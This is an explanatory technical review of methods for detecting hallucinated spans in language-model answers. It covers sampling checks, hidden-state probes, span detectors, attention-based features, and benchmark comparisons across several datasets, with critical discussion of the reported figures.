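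A model that wrongly says "Bristol" 90% of the time will say it in all ten answers about 35% of the time. More samples would not give the error a high score, since the share of disagreeing answers would settle at 0.1. *A statistical measure of trust in generative AI* (2026) lists repeated errors and cost as weaknesses of sampling.

One remedy is to compare the answer with those of a second model. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) describes a method that checks a model's answers against one another and then compares answers across models. If the second model answers "London", the first model's repeated error becomes visible.

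Wastl and colleagues obtained a higher IoU with GPT-4o-mini, which fits this explanation, though GPT-4o-mini may also answer more of the questions correctly. The comparison helps only if the second model is right. If it learned the same false birthplace, the comparison will miss the error, and if it consistently answers "Kent", a correct "London" will get the highest possible hallucination score.

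## What do hidden states and attention add?

Token probabilities and repeated answers both measure how strongly a model favours a word, so they miss mistakes the model makes with confidence. A classifier trained on labelled errors can instead learn any pattern in the model's internal values that tends to accompany a false word. Most such classifiers use hidden states. Others use attention weights, mainly to check answers that should be based on a supplied text.

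### How a linear probe works

A linear probe multiplies each number in a token's hidden state by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1:

score = σ(w · h + b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here h is the hidden state, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. For an invented hidden state of (2, −1, 0.5), weights of (0.8, −0.5, 1) and a constant of −1.2, the sum is 1.4 and the score is 0.80. Real hidden states are much longer. In Llama-3.1-8B, each token's hidden state has 4,096 numbers, so a probe has 4,097 values to learn.

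Obeso and colleagues attach their probes about 95% of the way through the model's layers, at layer 30 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B and layer 76 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B. They score each token from the hidden state at its own position, so the score, unlike entropy, can depend on whether the token is "London" or "Bristol".

Hidden states may also contain information that is missing from the probabilities. Obeso and colleagues cite research that found directions in these states corresponding to whether a model has information about a person or thing. A probe could use such a direction to raise the score of every specific detail about an obscure person, including details the model assigned high probability.

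### Training on whole entities

In this study, Claude labels entities, but the probe scores tokens. Obeso and colleagues give every token in an entity the entity's label and treat all other tokens as correct. A marked entity can include harmless tokens, so if Claude marks "in Bristol", the word "in" gets the same label as "Bristol".

Their training loss therefore shifts its focus as training proceeds:

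loss = (1 − ω) × error summed over all tokens + ω × error of the highest-scoring token in each entity, summed over entities

The error is −log(score) for a hallucinated item and −log(1 − score) for a correct one. The weight ω rises from 0 to 1 during training. In the first sum, tokens inside entities count ten times as much as other tokens because they are much rarer.

Suppose the probe scores "in" at 0.1, "Br" at 0.9 and "istol" at 0.3. Leaving out the factor of ten, the errors are:

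| Label of "in Bristol" | Error summed over the three tokens | Error of the highest-scoring token |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 3.61 | 0.11 |
| Correct | 2.76 | 2.30 |

If the phrase is hallucinated, the token sum also raises the scores of "in" and "istol". The other part of the loss is already small, because one high score is enough. If the phrase is correct, both parts penalise the high score on "Br".

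When ω reaches 1, tokens outside entities no longer affect the loss, and the long-answer tests exclude them too. A probe could therefore start raising false alarms on ordinary words late in training without changing its published results.

### Results on long answers

Obeso and colleagues trained the probes for the two Llama models on about 25,000 labelled answers from five models, including 3,000 short answers to trivia questions. They tested each probe on new answers from its own model. The table gives the AUROC for long answers, with the best of token entropy, perplexity and semantic entropy for comparison. The adapters in the last column also alter the language model.

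| Prompts | Model | Best uncertainty score | Linear probe | Probe with adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | Llama-3.3-70B | 0.71 (semantic entropy) | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| LongFact | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.76 (perplexity) | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| LongFact++ | Llama-3.3-70B | 0.74 (entropy) | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| LongFact++ | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.75 (perplexity) | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| HealthBench | Llama-3.3-70B | 0.65 (entropy) | 0.87 | 0.91 |
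| HealthBench | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.67 (entropy) | 0.86 | 0.90 |

The probes had their largest lead over the uncertainty scores on HealthBench, whose medical prompts were not in the training data. The probes did about as well there as on LongFact, while the uncertainty scores did worse.

Obeso and colleagues trained probes for three other models on only 2,000 of each model's own answers. On LongFact, the linear probes reached 0.82 for Gemma-2-9B, 0.84 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.85 for Mistral-Small-24B. Adapters raised these figures to 0.87, 0.89 and 0.89. The probes also worked on trivia and mathematics, although the linear probe for Llama-3.1-8B did no better there than the best uncertainty score.

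At a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of correct entities, the linear probe for the 70B model caught 65% of the hallucinated entities on LongFact, and the probe with adapters caught 72%. Semantic entropy, the best uncertainty score by this measure, caught 39%. In an answer with 40 correct entities and 10 false ones, the probe with adapters would flag about seven of the false ones and four of the correct ones. Obeso and colleagues consider this too unreliable for production use.

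They also asked the Llama models whether sentences in their own answers contained a hallucination. The AUROC for long answers was only 0.58 to 0.68, and training the models to answer this question helped little. So the probes' advantage doesn't come from information a user could easily get by asking the model.

The probes may have learned Claude's labelling mistakes. As a further check, Claude Opus 4 relabelled 224 answers from Llama-3.1-8B, which Claude Sonnet 4 had originally labelled. Both Llama probes had an AUROC about 0.01 higher against Opus's labels than against Sonnet's, so they had evidently not just learned mistakes specific to Sonnet. But the two Claude models may reject some of the same correct facts, so this check can't rule out shared errors.

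Obeso and colleagues also used the probes to stop a model mid-answer. If any token scored above 0.5, the software replaced the answer with a statement such as "I don't know". On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, Llama-3.3-70B then attempted 19.1% of the questions instead of 76.1%, and its accuracy on attempted questions rose from 27.9% to 50.4%. Wrong answers fell from about 55% to 9% of all questions, but correct answers also fell, from about 21% to 10%.

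### What the adapters change

A linear probe reads a model's hidden states without changing its output. Low-rank adapters (LoRA) change the model by adding a small correction, the product of two narrow matrices, to its weight matrices. Obeso and colleagues train adapters in every layer below the probe, which makes hallucinated and correct tokens easier to separate. The model also uses these layers to predict the next word, so the adapters can change its answers.

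To limit the damage, they add a penalty to the training loss:

total loss = (1 − λ) × probe loss + λ × penalty

The penalty is either the model's ordinary error in predicting the next token or KL divergence, which measures how much the new token probabilities differ from the original ones.

The table shows the effects on Llama-3.1-8B. For the win rate, GPT-4.1 compared the changed model's answers with the original's, so 50% means no overall difference. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning.

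| Version | KL divergence | Win rate | MMLU | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, model unchanged | 0 | 50.0% | 70.9% | 0.854 |
| Adapters, no penalty | 0.105 | 35.9% | 63.4% | 0.894 |
| Adapters, prediction penalty, λ = 0.01 | 0.050 | 34.4% | 67.4% | 0.894 |
| Adapters, prediction penalty, λ = 0.5 | 0.061 | 47.2% | 72.1% | 0.888 |
| Adapters, KL penalty, λ = 0.01 | 0.051 | 32.5% | 67.6% | 0.894 |
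| Adapters, KL penalty, λ = 0.5 | 0.005 | 52.8% | 71.2% | 0.890 |

The main results use the prediction penalty with λ = 0.01. For Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC of 0.89 on LongFact therefore comes from a model whose answers lost about two thirds of the comparisons with the original model's answers. The stronger KL penalty would have avoided this, since it preserves answer quality and lowers the AUROC by only 0.004. Obeso and colleagues recommend the KL penalty.

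Some changes could be useful. With a light penalty and the probe on the last layer, the adapted models sometimes became more cautious. In one example, Llama-3.3-70B gave the wrong name for a referee both with and without adapters, but with them it added that it couldn't confirm the name. Obeso and colleagues present such cases only as anecdotes. A user who wants no change could write the answer with the original model and score it with the adapted copy, though this requires a second pass.

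### Giving the probe more layers

A linear probe takes a weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state, so it can't represent every combination of evidence. Suppose one of those numbers is 1 for an English person, another is 1 for an English town, and each is 0 otherwise. An English person with a foreign birthplace and a foreign person with an English one would both deserve a closer look. But the probe can't score both of these mismatches above both matches, because the two mismatches' scores always have the same sum as the two matches' scores.

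A multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a small neural network with nonlinear steps between its layers, can do so. Liang and Wang (2025), in *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, compared an MLP probe with a linear one. The MLP probe has more layers of its own but still reads only one layer of the language model. Liang and Wang trained both probes on Qwen2.5-7B with LongFact answers labelled by Claude 4 Sonnet, and measured single tokens instead of entities.

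| Test answers | AUROC, linear | AUROC, MLP | Recall at 10% false alarms, linear | Recall at 10% false alarms, MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | 0.902 | 0.953 | 69% | 70% |
| LongFact-Augmented | 0.889 | 0.940 | 61% | 64% |
| HealthBench | 0.965 | 0.955 | 74% | 77% |
| TriviaQA | 0.834 | 0.922 | 17% | 69% |

The AUROC figures are doubtful because all eight match the paper's accuracy figures to four decimal places. Unlike AUROC, accuracy depends on the chosen threshold, so one set of numbers was probably copied from the other. If the figures are really accuracy, they reveal little, because a detector that marks nothing is also highly accurate when hallucinated tokens are rare.

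Recall at a fixed false-alarm rate is more informative. By that measure, the MLP gains only one to four percentage points on long answers. The larger gain on TriviaQA may be partly due to an unusually weak linear probe. Obeso and colleagues' linear probe for Llama-3.1-8B caught 76% of wrong trivia answers at the same false-alarm rate, although it was trained partly on trivia questions and scored only the answer itself.

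The training loss could also explain some of the difference. Liang and Wang's loss includes a focal term, which gives more weight to tokens that are hard to classify. Removing that term reduced the MLP's recall by 44 percentage points, far more than the gap between the two probes on long answers. The comparison is a fair test of the extra layers only if both probes were trained with the same loss.

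Ranking tokens better doesn't guarantee marking hallucinated ones better. On LongFact-Augmented, at the threshold used for precision and recall, the MLP found 7.8% of hallucinated tokens, while the linear probe found 58%.

### Predicting spans and scores together

A token probe leaves the software to join high-scoring tokens into spans. SpanUQ, the detector that Zhang and colleagues built, finds the spans itself and gives each one a score. It has about 25 million trainable parameters and reads a frozen language model. The design comes from DETR, a 2020 program that finds objects in images. An answer passes through these steps:

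1. The software averages the hidden states of three nearby layers. For Qwen3-14B, these are layers 22, 24 and 26 of 40, where separate tests had found the most useful information.
2. It reduces each token's 5,120 numbers to 512, and a small transformer combines information from different parts of the answer.
3. Thirty-two learned "queries" search the answer in parallel. Each can settle on one span, and attention between the queries discourages duplicates.
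4. Each query predicts where its span starts and ends.
5. It collects information from the tokens between those boundaries, with more weight on the informative ones. From this it predicts an uncertainty score and how likely the span is to be a real one.
6. The software feeds the scores back for another round. The final score is 0.7 times the new one plus 0.3 times the old one.
7. It discards queries that probably found no real span.

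SpanUQ predicts span boundaries as continuous numbers, so training can also use errors in the uncertainty score to improve the boundaries. The model learns only to find spans for the first 15 rounds of training, then learns spans and scores together for up to 25 more.

For each score, SpanUQ predicts a mixture of three beta distributions, flexible curves between 0 and 1. A mixture suits the training labels, most of which are close to 0 or 1. The span's score is the weighted average of the curves' means. If the means are 0.05, 0.50 and 0.95 and the weights are 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2, the score is 0.035 + 0.05 + 0.19, or 0.275. Using three curves instead of one raised the AUROC from 0.920 to 0.933, and the repeated round raised it to 0.939.

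Separate queries also allow spans to overlap. "Lovelace was born in 1815" and "born in Bristol" can both include "born", whereas a standard tagger gives each token only one label. Zhang and colleagues tested such a tagger and got an F1 of just 0.079 for finding spans. Overlap complicates word highlighting, because "born" would have two scores and the software would need a rule for combining them.

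SpanUQ found spans with an F1 of 0.910 (precision 0.857, recall 0.970). The best simple alternative, a sliding window of 20 tokens, reached 0.653. These figures cover all spans that make a checkable statement, whether true or false, so they don't measure how well SpanUQ finds errors.

The matching rule is also lenient. A predicted span counts as correct if its IoU with a labelled span is at least 0.3. For example, the predicted span "born in 1815 in Bristol" would match the labelled span "Bristol", with a character-level IoU of 7/23, or 0.304. A match this loose can direct a fact-checker to the right part of a sentence but can't show which word is wrong.

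Zhang and colleagues then measured how well the scores separate spans with labels of at least 0.5 from the rest:

| Model | SpanUQ | MLP probe | SelfCheckGPT | Token entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.944 | 0.873 | 0.782 | 0.575 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.939 | 0.881 | 0.808 | 0.603 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.936 | 0.893 | 0.813 | 0.592 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.930 | 0.884 | 0.801 | 0.580 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.908 | 0.863 | 0.816 | 0.569 |

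The MLP probe is the most useful comparison because it also reads hidden states and even receives the correct span boundaries. SelfCheckGPT is at a disadvantage because the version tested here gives the whole answer one score, which Zhang and colleagues copy to every span.

SpanUQ was also tested on the 2,000 spans that people had checked against outside sources, of which 18.6% were false. After it rejected the 400 spans with the highest scores, 10.5% of the remaining spans were false. The rejected spans therefore included about 205 false ones, or 55% of all the false spans in the sample. Rejecting 400 spans by token entropy would have removed about 130 false ones.

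### Why the two sets of figures can't be ranked

The scores of 0.94 for SpanUQ and 0.90 for Obeso and colleagues' best probe on LongFact don't show which method detects false statements better, because they were measured against different kinds of labels. If a model wrongly gives Lovelace's birthplace as Bristol in all 20 samples, SpanUQ's label is 0, so a low score counts as correct. Claude's web search should label the same answer hallucinated, so a low score would count as a miss.

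In the human check, the labels themselves separate false spans from true ones with an AUROC of about 0.85, if we treat all labels within each of the five published ranges as equal. Exact labels might do better or worse, but a detector that reproduced them perfectly would still misclassify some spans.

The models, prompts and units also differ. Token entropy has an AUROC of 0.57 to 0.60 on Zhang and colleagues' spans but 0.71 to 0.74 on Obeso and colleagues' LongFact entities. Part of that difference may come from averaging over a span instead of taking the maximum. The difference is larger than the gap between the two detectors, so only a test on the same answers with the same labels could show which detector is better.

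### Attention to the source

When an answer should follow a document, a natural warning sign is that the model pays little attention to the document while writing. Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, turned this idea into a detector. For every attention head and every new token, they calculate

lookback ratio = average attention per source token / (average attention per source token + average attention per token already written)

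Suppose the source has 100 tokens and the model has written eight. If a head puts 60% of its attention on the source and 40% on the model's own text, the average attention per token is 0.006 for the source and 0.05 for the written text. The ratio, which is the source average divided by the sum of both averages, is 0.11. After 100 written tokens, the same split gives averages of 0.006 and 0.004 and a ratio of 0.60. The ratio can therefore rise as the answer gets longer, even if the head keeps splitting its attention the same way.

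Llama-2-7B has 1,024 attention heads, so each token gets 1,024 ratios. Chuang and colleagues average each head's ratio over a span and train a logistic regression, which has the same formula as a linear probe, on those averages. The classifier learns which heads matter and whether a low ratio in each one indicates an error.

Like entropy, a single token's ratios don't depend on which token the model picks. The model distributes its attention before it picks the next token, and Chuang and colleagues note that all possible tokens share the same attention pattern at that step. The ratios for a one-token city name would be the same for "London" and "Bristol", so they can show that the model wasn't using the source at that point but not whether it wrote the wrong city. In a longer span, the ratios of later tokens can depend on the earlier words.

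For training and testing, Llama-2-7B wrote 1,000 news summaries and 2,655 answers to questions that came with documents, and GPT-4o marked the hallucinated parts. The table compares Lookback Lens and a classifier trained on hidden states from layer 28 by AUROC.

| What the classifier scores | Training data | Test data | Lookback Lens | Hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplied spans | Questions | Questions | 0.91 | 0.91 |
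| Supplied spans | Summaries | Summaries | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Supplied spans | Questions | Summaries | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Supplied spans | Summaries | Questions | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Windows of eight tokens | Questions | Questions | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| Windows of eight tokens | Summaries | Summaries | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Windows of eight tokens | Questions | Summaries | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Windows of eight tokens | Summaries | Questions | 0.66 | 0.59 |

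When the spans are supplied, classifiers using hidden states and attention perform about equally well. With windows, the hidden-state classifier does much better than the attention classifier on the task it was trained on and worse on the other task. Chuang and colleagues conclude that the hidden-state classifier overfits. Its results on the task it was trained on also improve when it scores windows instead of supplied spans, which is odd because windows can mix true and false text and so are harder to score. If windows from one answer ended up in both the training and test halves, the classifier could have learned to recognise the answer.

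Lookback Lens scores 0.66, only moderately better than guessing, when it searches unfamiliar text without being given span boundaries. This is the situation closest to ordinary use.

### Attention within the answer

Ogasa and Arase (2025), in *Hallucination Detection using Multi-View Attention Features*, look at how the words of an answer attend to one another. They calculate three features for every token and attention head:

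- **Average incoming attention** is how much attention the token receives from itself and later tokens. A low value may mean that the rest of the answer doesn't rely on it.
- **Incoming attention entropy** measures how evenly this attention is spread over the tokens that give it.
- **Outgoing attention entropy** measures how evenly the token distributes its own attention over earlier ones.

Earlier tokens would otherwise have an unfair advantage or disadvantage. At position 10, evenly spread attention gives each token 0.1, but at position 100 it gives each only 0.01. Ogasa and Arase therefore multiply each weight by the position of the token that gives the attention, so that an even share is always 1. The average incoming attention of token j in an answer of T tokens is then

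average = sum over positions i from j to T of (i × attention from i to j) / (T − j + 1)

They also divide both entropies by their highest possible values.

Llama-3-8B has 1,024 attention heads, which give each token 3,072 features. A small transformer processes the features of the whole answer. A conditional random field, a model that scores entire sequences of labels, then uses the transformer's output to decide which tokens to mark. It can learn that hallucinated tokens usually come in runs, so the method doesn't need a threshold or a later step to join separate words.

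The incoming features depend on later words, so they require a finished answer and can't give live warnings as Obeso and colleagues' probes can. They also provide less evidence about words near the end. In the Lovelace sentence, "Bristol" comes last, so its tokens receive attention only from the name itself.

Ogasa and Arase tested the method on RAGTruth. Because some answers come from GPT-4 and other closed models, they ran every answer through Llama-3-8B and gave its attention weights to the detector. The table gives token F1 out of 100. In the "adjusted" version, each attention weight also reflects how much the attended token contributes to the head's output.

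| Method | Question answering | Structured data to text | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| All features, raw attention | 56.3 | 55.3 | 42.7 |
| All features, adjusted attention | 55.6 | 55.2 | 44.5 |
| Average incoming attention only, adjusted | 45.9 | 54.0 | 40.9 |
| Llama-3-8B fine-tuned to report spans | 59.7 | 50.4 | 41.6 |
| Lookback Lens, windows of eight tokens | 20.5 | 0.6 | 0.0 |

The attention features beat the fine-tuned model by about five points on texts written from structured data and by up to three on summaries, but lost on question answering. The small gaps on summaries and question answering are less certain than the one on structured data, since only 204 of the 900 summaries and 160 of the 900 answers in the test set contain a hallucination, compared with 579 of the 900 structured-data texts. In the final version, *Hallucinated Span Detection with Multi-View Attention Features*,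 Ogasa and Arase again report an advantage on tasks with longer inputs.

One summary offers free park entry "on April 18-19 and 25-26", while the source mentions only one free weekend. The fine-tuned model missed the error. The attention detector marked the whole quoted phrase except "on", for a character IoU of 21/24, or 0.88.

Lookback Lens may be better than its F1 of zero suggests. Ogasa and Arase found that it had learned to label almost every token as correct, because hallucinated tokens are rare in RAGTruth. On question answering, 54% of the tokens it marked were hallucinated, but it found only 13% of the hallucinated tokens. A lower threshold might have produced a much higher F1. F1 depends only on the final marks, so these results don't show how well the lookback ratios ranked the tokens.

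### What trained detectors cost

The main difficulty is getting labelled data. Obeso and colleagues trained useful linear probes on 2,000 answers per model, but Claude had to search the web to check the entities in each answer. Zhang and colleagues avoid web searches, but a language model has to compare every claim with 20 sampled answers. For the roughly 293,000 spans in their dataset, that is about 5.9 million comparisons.

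Once trained, the detectors that read hidden states need little computation. A linear probe needs one multiplication per number in the hidden state, and SpanUQ adds less than 3% to the time the language model takes to process the text. Attention can take more computation to use. Llama-3-8B has 1,024 attention heads, so with the average RAGTruth summarisation input of 723 tokens, it calculates over 740,000 attention weights on the input for each new token, compared with 4,096 numbers in a hidden state. Much of the software that speeds up attention never stores these weights, so an attention detector may need slower code.

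All these methods need a model's internals, so scoring text from a closed model requires running the finished answer through an open-weight model, as was done with Llama-3-8B for GPT-4's answers.

A probe also works only on hidden states from the model it was trained on, even if it can score text written by other models. A probe for Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 weights, while a Qwen3-14B hidden state has 5,120 numbers. Even if the sizes matched, the same position would have a different meaning in another model. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained a separate SpanUQ for each of their five models and repeated the labelling each time. *LEMON* (2026) aims to learn from attention maps in a way that lets a detector work on new language models without retraining.

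## Which methods do best when tested on the same marked text?

Focus is the best of the probability scores on both HalluEntity and PsiloQA. But on PsiloQA and in the Mu-SHROOM competition, the leading detectors check each answer against a reference text and do far better than simple probability scores. Both comparisons are uneven, because Focus gains from scoring only certain types of words, and the detectors that beat it had information and training that the probability scores lacked.

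### Probability scores on HalluEntity

Yeh and colleagues calculated five scores for the entities in HalluEntity, 15% of which are hallucinated. The table shows the results with Llama3-8B as the scoring model. The last column is calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Score | AUROC | AP | Best F1 | Errors found at that threshold | Entities marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative log-likelihood | 0.57 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 74% | 62% |
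| Entropy | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 86% | 78% |
| Claim-Conditioned Probability (CCP) | 0.57 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 100% | 100% |
| Shifting Attention to Relevance (SAR) | 0.67 | 0.27 | 0.34 | 51% | 29% |
| Focus | 0.78 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 66% | 26% |
| Mark everything | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 100% | 100% |

Marking a random 62% of the entities would find about 62% of the errors. Marking the 62% with the highest negative log-likelihood finds 74% of them, which is only a small improvement. Focus finds 66% of the errors by marking about a quarter of the entities, but more than three in five of the entities it marks are not errors.

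The choice of scoring model hardly affects this order. Focus had the highest AUROC and AP with all 17 models. Even its lowest AP, 0.281 with Gemma-2-9B, is slightly above SAR's highest, 0.279 with phi-2.

For 16 of the 17 models, including Llama3-8B, no CCP threshold gave a better F1 than marking every entity as an error. The exception was phi-2, where CCP found 27% of the errors and reached an F1 of 0.266, compared with 0.261 for marking every entity.

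CCP can still have an AP well above the baseline's 0.15 if the few entities it scores highest include many errors, even if its scores barely rank the rest. For example, if half of the top 5% of entities were hallucinated, marking only that 5% would give a precision of 0.50 but an F1 of 0.25. CCP might then help a fact-checker choose a few entities to check first, even though it is no use for highlighting all the errors.

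All five scores look weak on biographies with few errors. In the 54 biographies where less than 10% of the entities are hallucinated, Yeh and colleagues found that the best F1 was only about 0.2. But marking every entity as hallucinated would give an F1 of at most 0.18 there, so some of the drop in F1 comes from the rarity of errors rather than worse ranking.

### How much Focus owes to its keyword filter

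Focus suits HalluEntity because it ranks every keyword above every other word, and HalluEntity counts neutral words such as "he" as correct. The other four scores can rank a neutral word above a wrong birthplace.

A rough calculation shows how much a filter could achieve on its own. Nouns, proper nouns and numbers make up about 40% of the words in HalluEntity. The hallucination rates for each word type imply that this group contains about 60% of the hallucinated words and 35% of the correct ones. For a detector that marks all of these words without using any probabilities,

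AUROC = 0.5 + (0.60 − 0.35) / 2 = 0.625

This estimate is already better than the 0.57 for negative log-likelihood, entropy and CCP. It is for single words, and the filter would probably do better on entities, because a preposition inside a false name counts as a missed error when words are scored separately, but the name as a whole still contains keywords.

Focus scores tend to rise as a sentence goes on. The hallucination rate also rises, from 9% in the first six words to 36% in the last six.

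The filter could therefore account for much of Focus's lead, and position could add to it. Yeh and colleagues did not apply the filter to the other scores. Comparing Focus with negative log-likelihood restricted to the same keywords would be more informative, because any remaining gap would have to come from the rest of Focus's formula.

### Encoders and prompted models on PsiloQA

Rykov and colleagues compared the probability scores with encoders, transformers that read a whole text at once, so each token's hidden state can depend on words both before and after it. An encoder with a small classification layer can label each token of an answer as supported or unsupported, but it does not write text.

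The three encoder detectors in the test receive the source passage, the question and the answer together. LettuceDetect is a ready-made detector whose developers trained ModernBERT on RAGTruth. ModernBERT is an encoder trained mostly on English text that can read up to 8,192 tokens. Rykov and colleagues trained the other two detectors on PsiloQA, one from ModernBERT and one from mmBERT, a multilingual encoder with 307 million parameters.

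The comparison also included two methods based on larger language models. In FActScore, GPT-4o checks each claim against the passage. In the other, Qwen2.5-32B marks spans directly, with three worked examples in its prompt.

The table gives AP and IoU out of 100. The averages give all 14 languages equal weight.

| Method | AP, English | IoU, English | Average AP | Average IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
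| Token probability | 59.4 | 45.7 | 48.0 | 34.5 |
| CCP | 62.5 | 45.7 | 49.9 | 34.7 |
| Focus | 63.6 | 45.7 | 52.3 | 36.8 |
| LettuceDetect | 54.2 | 43.3 | 41.5 | 37.2 |
| ModernBERT, trained on PsiloQA | 81.6 | 68.2 | 66.9 | 58.6 |
| mmBERT, trained on PsiloQA | 84.9 | 70.7 | 74.8 | 62.3 |
| FActScore with GPT-4o | 62.4 | 25.8 | 60.4 | 23.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, three examples | 63.2 | 40.0 | 64.6 | 38.3 |

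mmBERT had the highest IoU in 12 languages and the highest AP in 11. Qwen2.5-32B had a better AP in German and Chinese, as did FActScore in Basque.

Focus again had the highest AP of the three probability scores in most languages, but its lead was much smaller than on HalluEntity. One likely reason is that the keyword filter helps less here. PsiloQA's AP counts characters, so wrongly flagging a short word like "in" or "he" lowers it only slightly. The filter can even lower AP when GPT-4o marks a whole phrase. If the marked span is "in the summer of 1932", Focus gives "in", "the" and "of" a score of 0, although all three count as hallucinated.

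### Did the probability scores mark everything?

The identical IoUs in English, Czech, Finnish and Hindi suggest that all three probability scores may have marked nearly everything. The other languages add to this suspicion, since token probability and CCP have the same IoU to two decimal places in ten of the 14 languages, although their AP differs in all ten.

Unless the test answers are very different from the rest, the thresholds must have been too low, not too high. Thresholds so high that the methods marked nothing would also produce ties, but the IoU would then equal the share of error-free answers. About 46% of PsiloQA's nearly 23,000 English answers, or more than 10,000, would have to be error-free. The same reasoning gives at least 6,500 error-free answers in Czech, Finnish and Hindi, yet the whole dataset has only about 14,000.

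A threshold chosen for the best IoU can easily end up that low. If 46% of an answer is hallucinated, marking a random half of the answer gives an IoU of about 0.32, while marking all of it gives 0.46. A score has to rank the characters fairly well before marking less text gives a higher IoU than marking everything.

Anyone with the test set could check this by calculating the IoU for marking everything, which is the share of marked characters in each answer, averaged over all answers. Until then, the shared IoU is only a probable baseline, and the table compares the other methods with it.

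| Language | IoU shared by the three scores | LettuceDetect | FActScore | Qwen2.5-32B | mmBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 45.7 | 43.3 | 25.8 | 40.0 | 70.7 |
| Finnish | 53.1 | 56.4 | 28.2 | 34.7 | 68.2 |
| Hindi | 43.5 | 17.0 | 21.0 | 44.6 | 61.2 |
| Czech | 33.7 | 30.1 | 10.4 | 46.8 | 48.8 |

If the shared figure is the score for marking everything, FActScore falls below it in all four languages, LettuceDetect in three and Qwen2.5-32B in two. The two encoders trained on PsiloQA beat it in all four. Focus's higher score in English (45.7, against 25.8 for FActScore) may not mean that it locates errors better, because its marks may contain no information about location.

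Focus did produce useful marks in some other languages. In Spanish, its IoU was 42.2, compared with 33.7 for both token probability and CCP. Those two methods also tied in Swedish and Farsi, where Focus scored about nine and eight points higher, respectively.

### What the encoders had that the scores lacked

The encoders read the same Wikipedia passage that GPT-4o used to label the errors. They can find a wrong birth year by comparing the year in the answer with the one in the passage. The probability scores depend on what the language model learned in training, and the models in this test answered without seeing the passage.

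ModernBERT and mmBERT were also trained on 63,792 PsiloQA answers labelled in the same way as the test answers, so they could have learned how long GPT-4o's spans usually are and whether those spans include words such as "in". For the probability scores, Rykov and colleagues used labelled answers only to set a threshold for each language.

LettuceDetect helps to separate the two advantages because it reads the passage but was not trained on PsiloQA. Its English AP is 54.2, lower than that of all three probability scores. Training the same type of encoder with the same settings on PsiloQA instead of RAGTruth raises the AP to 81.6. So access to the passage was not enough to beat the probability scores, and suitable training data made a large difference. RAGTruth's long answers and spans may have prepared LettuceDetect poorly for PsiloQA's mostly short spans.

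The passage may still be important, because training may have taught the encoders how to use it. Measuring its value would require training mmBERT on the same answers without the passages, an experiment that Rykov and colleagues do not report.

mmBERT's results may also be close to the highest that these labels can support. On 100 English answers, GPT-4o's marks had an AP of 84.3 and an IoU of 71.0 against the pooled marks of three people. Against GPT-4o's marks on the English test set, mmBERT has almost the same figures, 84.9 and 70.7. If another detector did much better, it might only be copying more of GPT-4o's habits.

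The encoders' lead is still useful to someone who has a trustworthy source text and enough labelled answers. Someone without a source can't use these encoders in the same way, but can still get token probabilities for any answer from an open-weight model.

### Retrieved evidence at Mu-SHROOM

Mu-SHROOM provides a broader comparison, using answers marked by human annotators. Teams could use any method, and many searched for reference texts themselves. The table shows selected English entries from the official ranking by Vázquez and colleagues.

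| Team or baseline | Main approach | IoU | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| iai_MSU | Retrieval, then self-correction and several combined outputs | 0.651 | 0.629 |
| UCSC | Retrieval and prompted models | 0.615 | 0.546 |
| HalluSearch | Retrieved evidence for each claim | 0.566 | 0.536 |
| SmurfCat | Fine-tuned Qwen models combined with uncertainty scores | 0.524 | 0.596 |
| DeepPavlov | Internal values of language models | 0.499 | 0.602 |
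| Mark everything | None | 0.349 | 0 |
| MALTO | Token probabilities from a larger model | 0.327 | 0.310 |
| COGUMELO | Perplexity and a model trained to recognise names | 0.311 | 0.228 |
| FENJI | Retrieved passages and Flan-T5, an older language model | 0.186 | 0 |
| Howard University | Unusual patterns in the raw token scores | 0.133 | 0.275 |
| Mark nothing | None | 0.033 | 0 |

The entries that rely mainly on token probabilities or raw token scores do worse than the baseline of marking everything, although their correlations are positive, so they rank characters better than chance. MALTO's deficit is small and uncertain, since marking everything beat it in only about 75% of the samples when Vázquez and colleagues repeatedly resampled the test answers.

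Howard University's results are more informative because the team entered all 14 languages. Its system detects anomalies in the sequence of raw token scores. It beat marking all the text as hallucinated only in Catalan and Czech.

DeepPavlov's result shows that information from inside a language model can be more useful than this. Its rank correlation in English is higher than HalluSearch's, but its IoU is lower. The organisers describe the method only as "white-box", meaning that it reads a model's internal values, so we can't credit its success to token probabilities in particular.

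The organisers fine-tuned XLM-R, a multilingual encoder, to label the tokens of an answer, but gave it no means of checking facts. Its English IoU was 0.031, slightly worse than marking nothing. The comparison with mmBERT suggests that access to a source helps, but the two models also differ in training data.

Across all languages, just over half of the submissions used retrieval. After adjusting for each language's difficulty, Vázquez and colleagues found that a random submission with retrieval had a higher IoU than a random one without it about 70% of the time, and a higher rank correlation 66% of the time.

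These percentages can't isolate the effect of evidence. Teams described their own systems, and one team could submit many versions. Teams also used different language models. Submissions that used a DeepSeek model beat other submissions on IoU 78% of the time, compared with 35% for those that used a Llama model. If teams with stronger models were more likely to use retrieval, the models explain part of retrieval's apparent advantage.

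### The same detector with and without evidence

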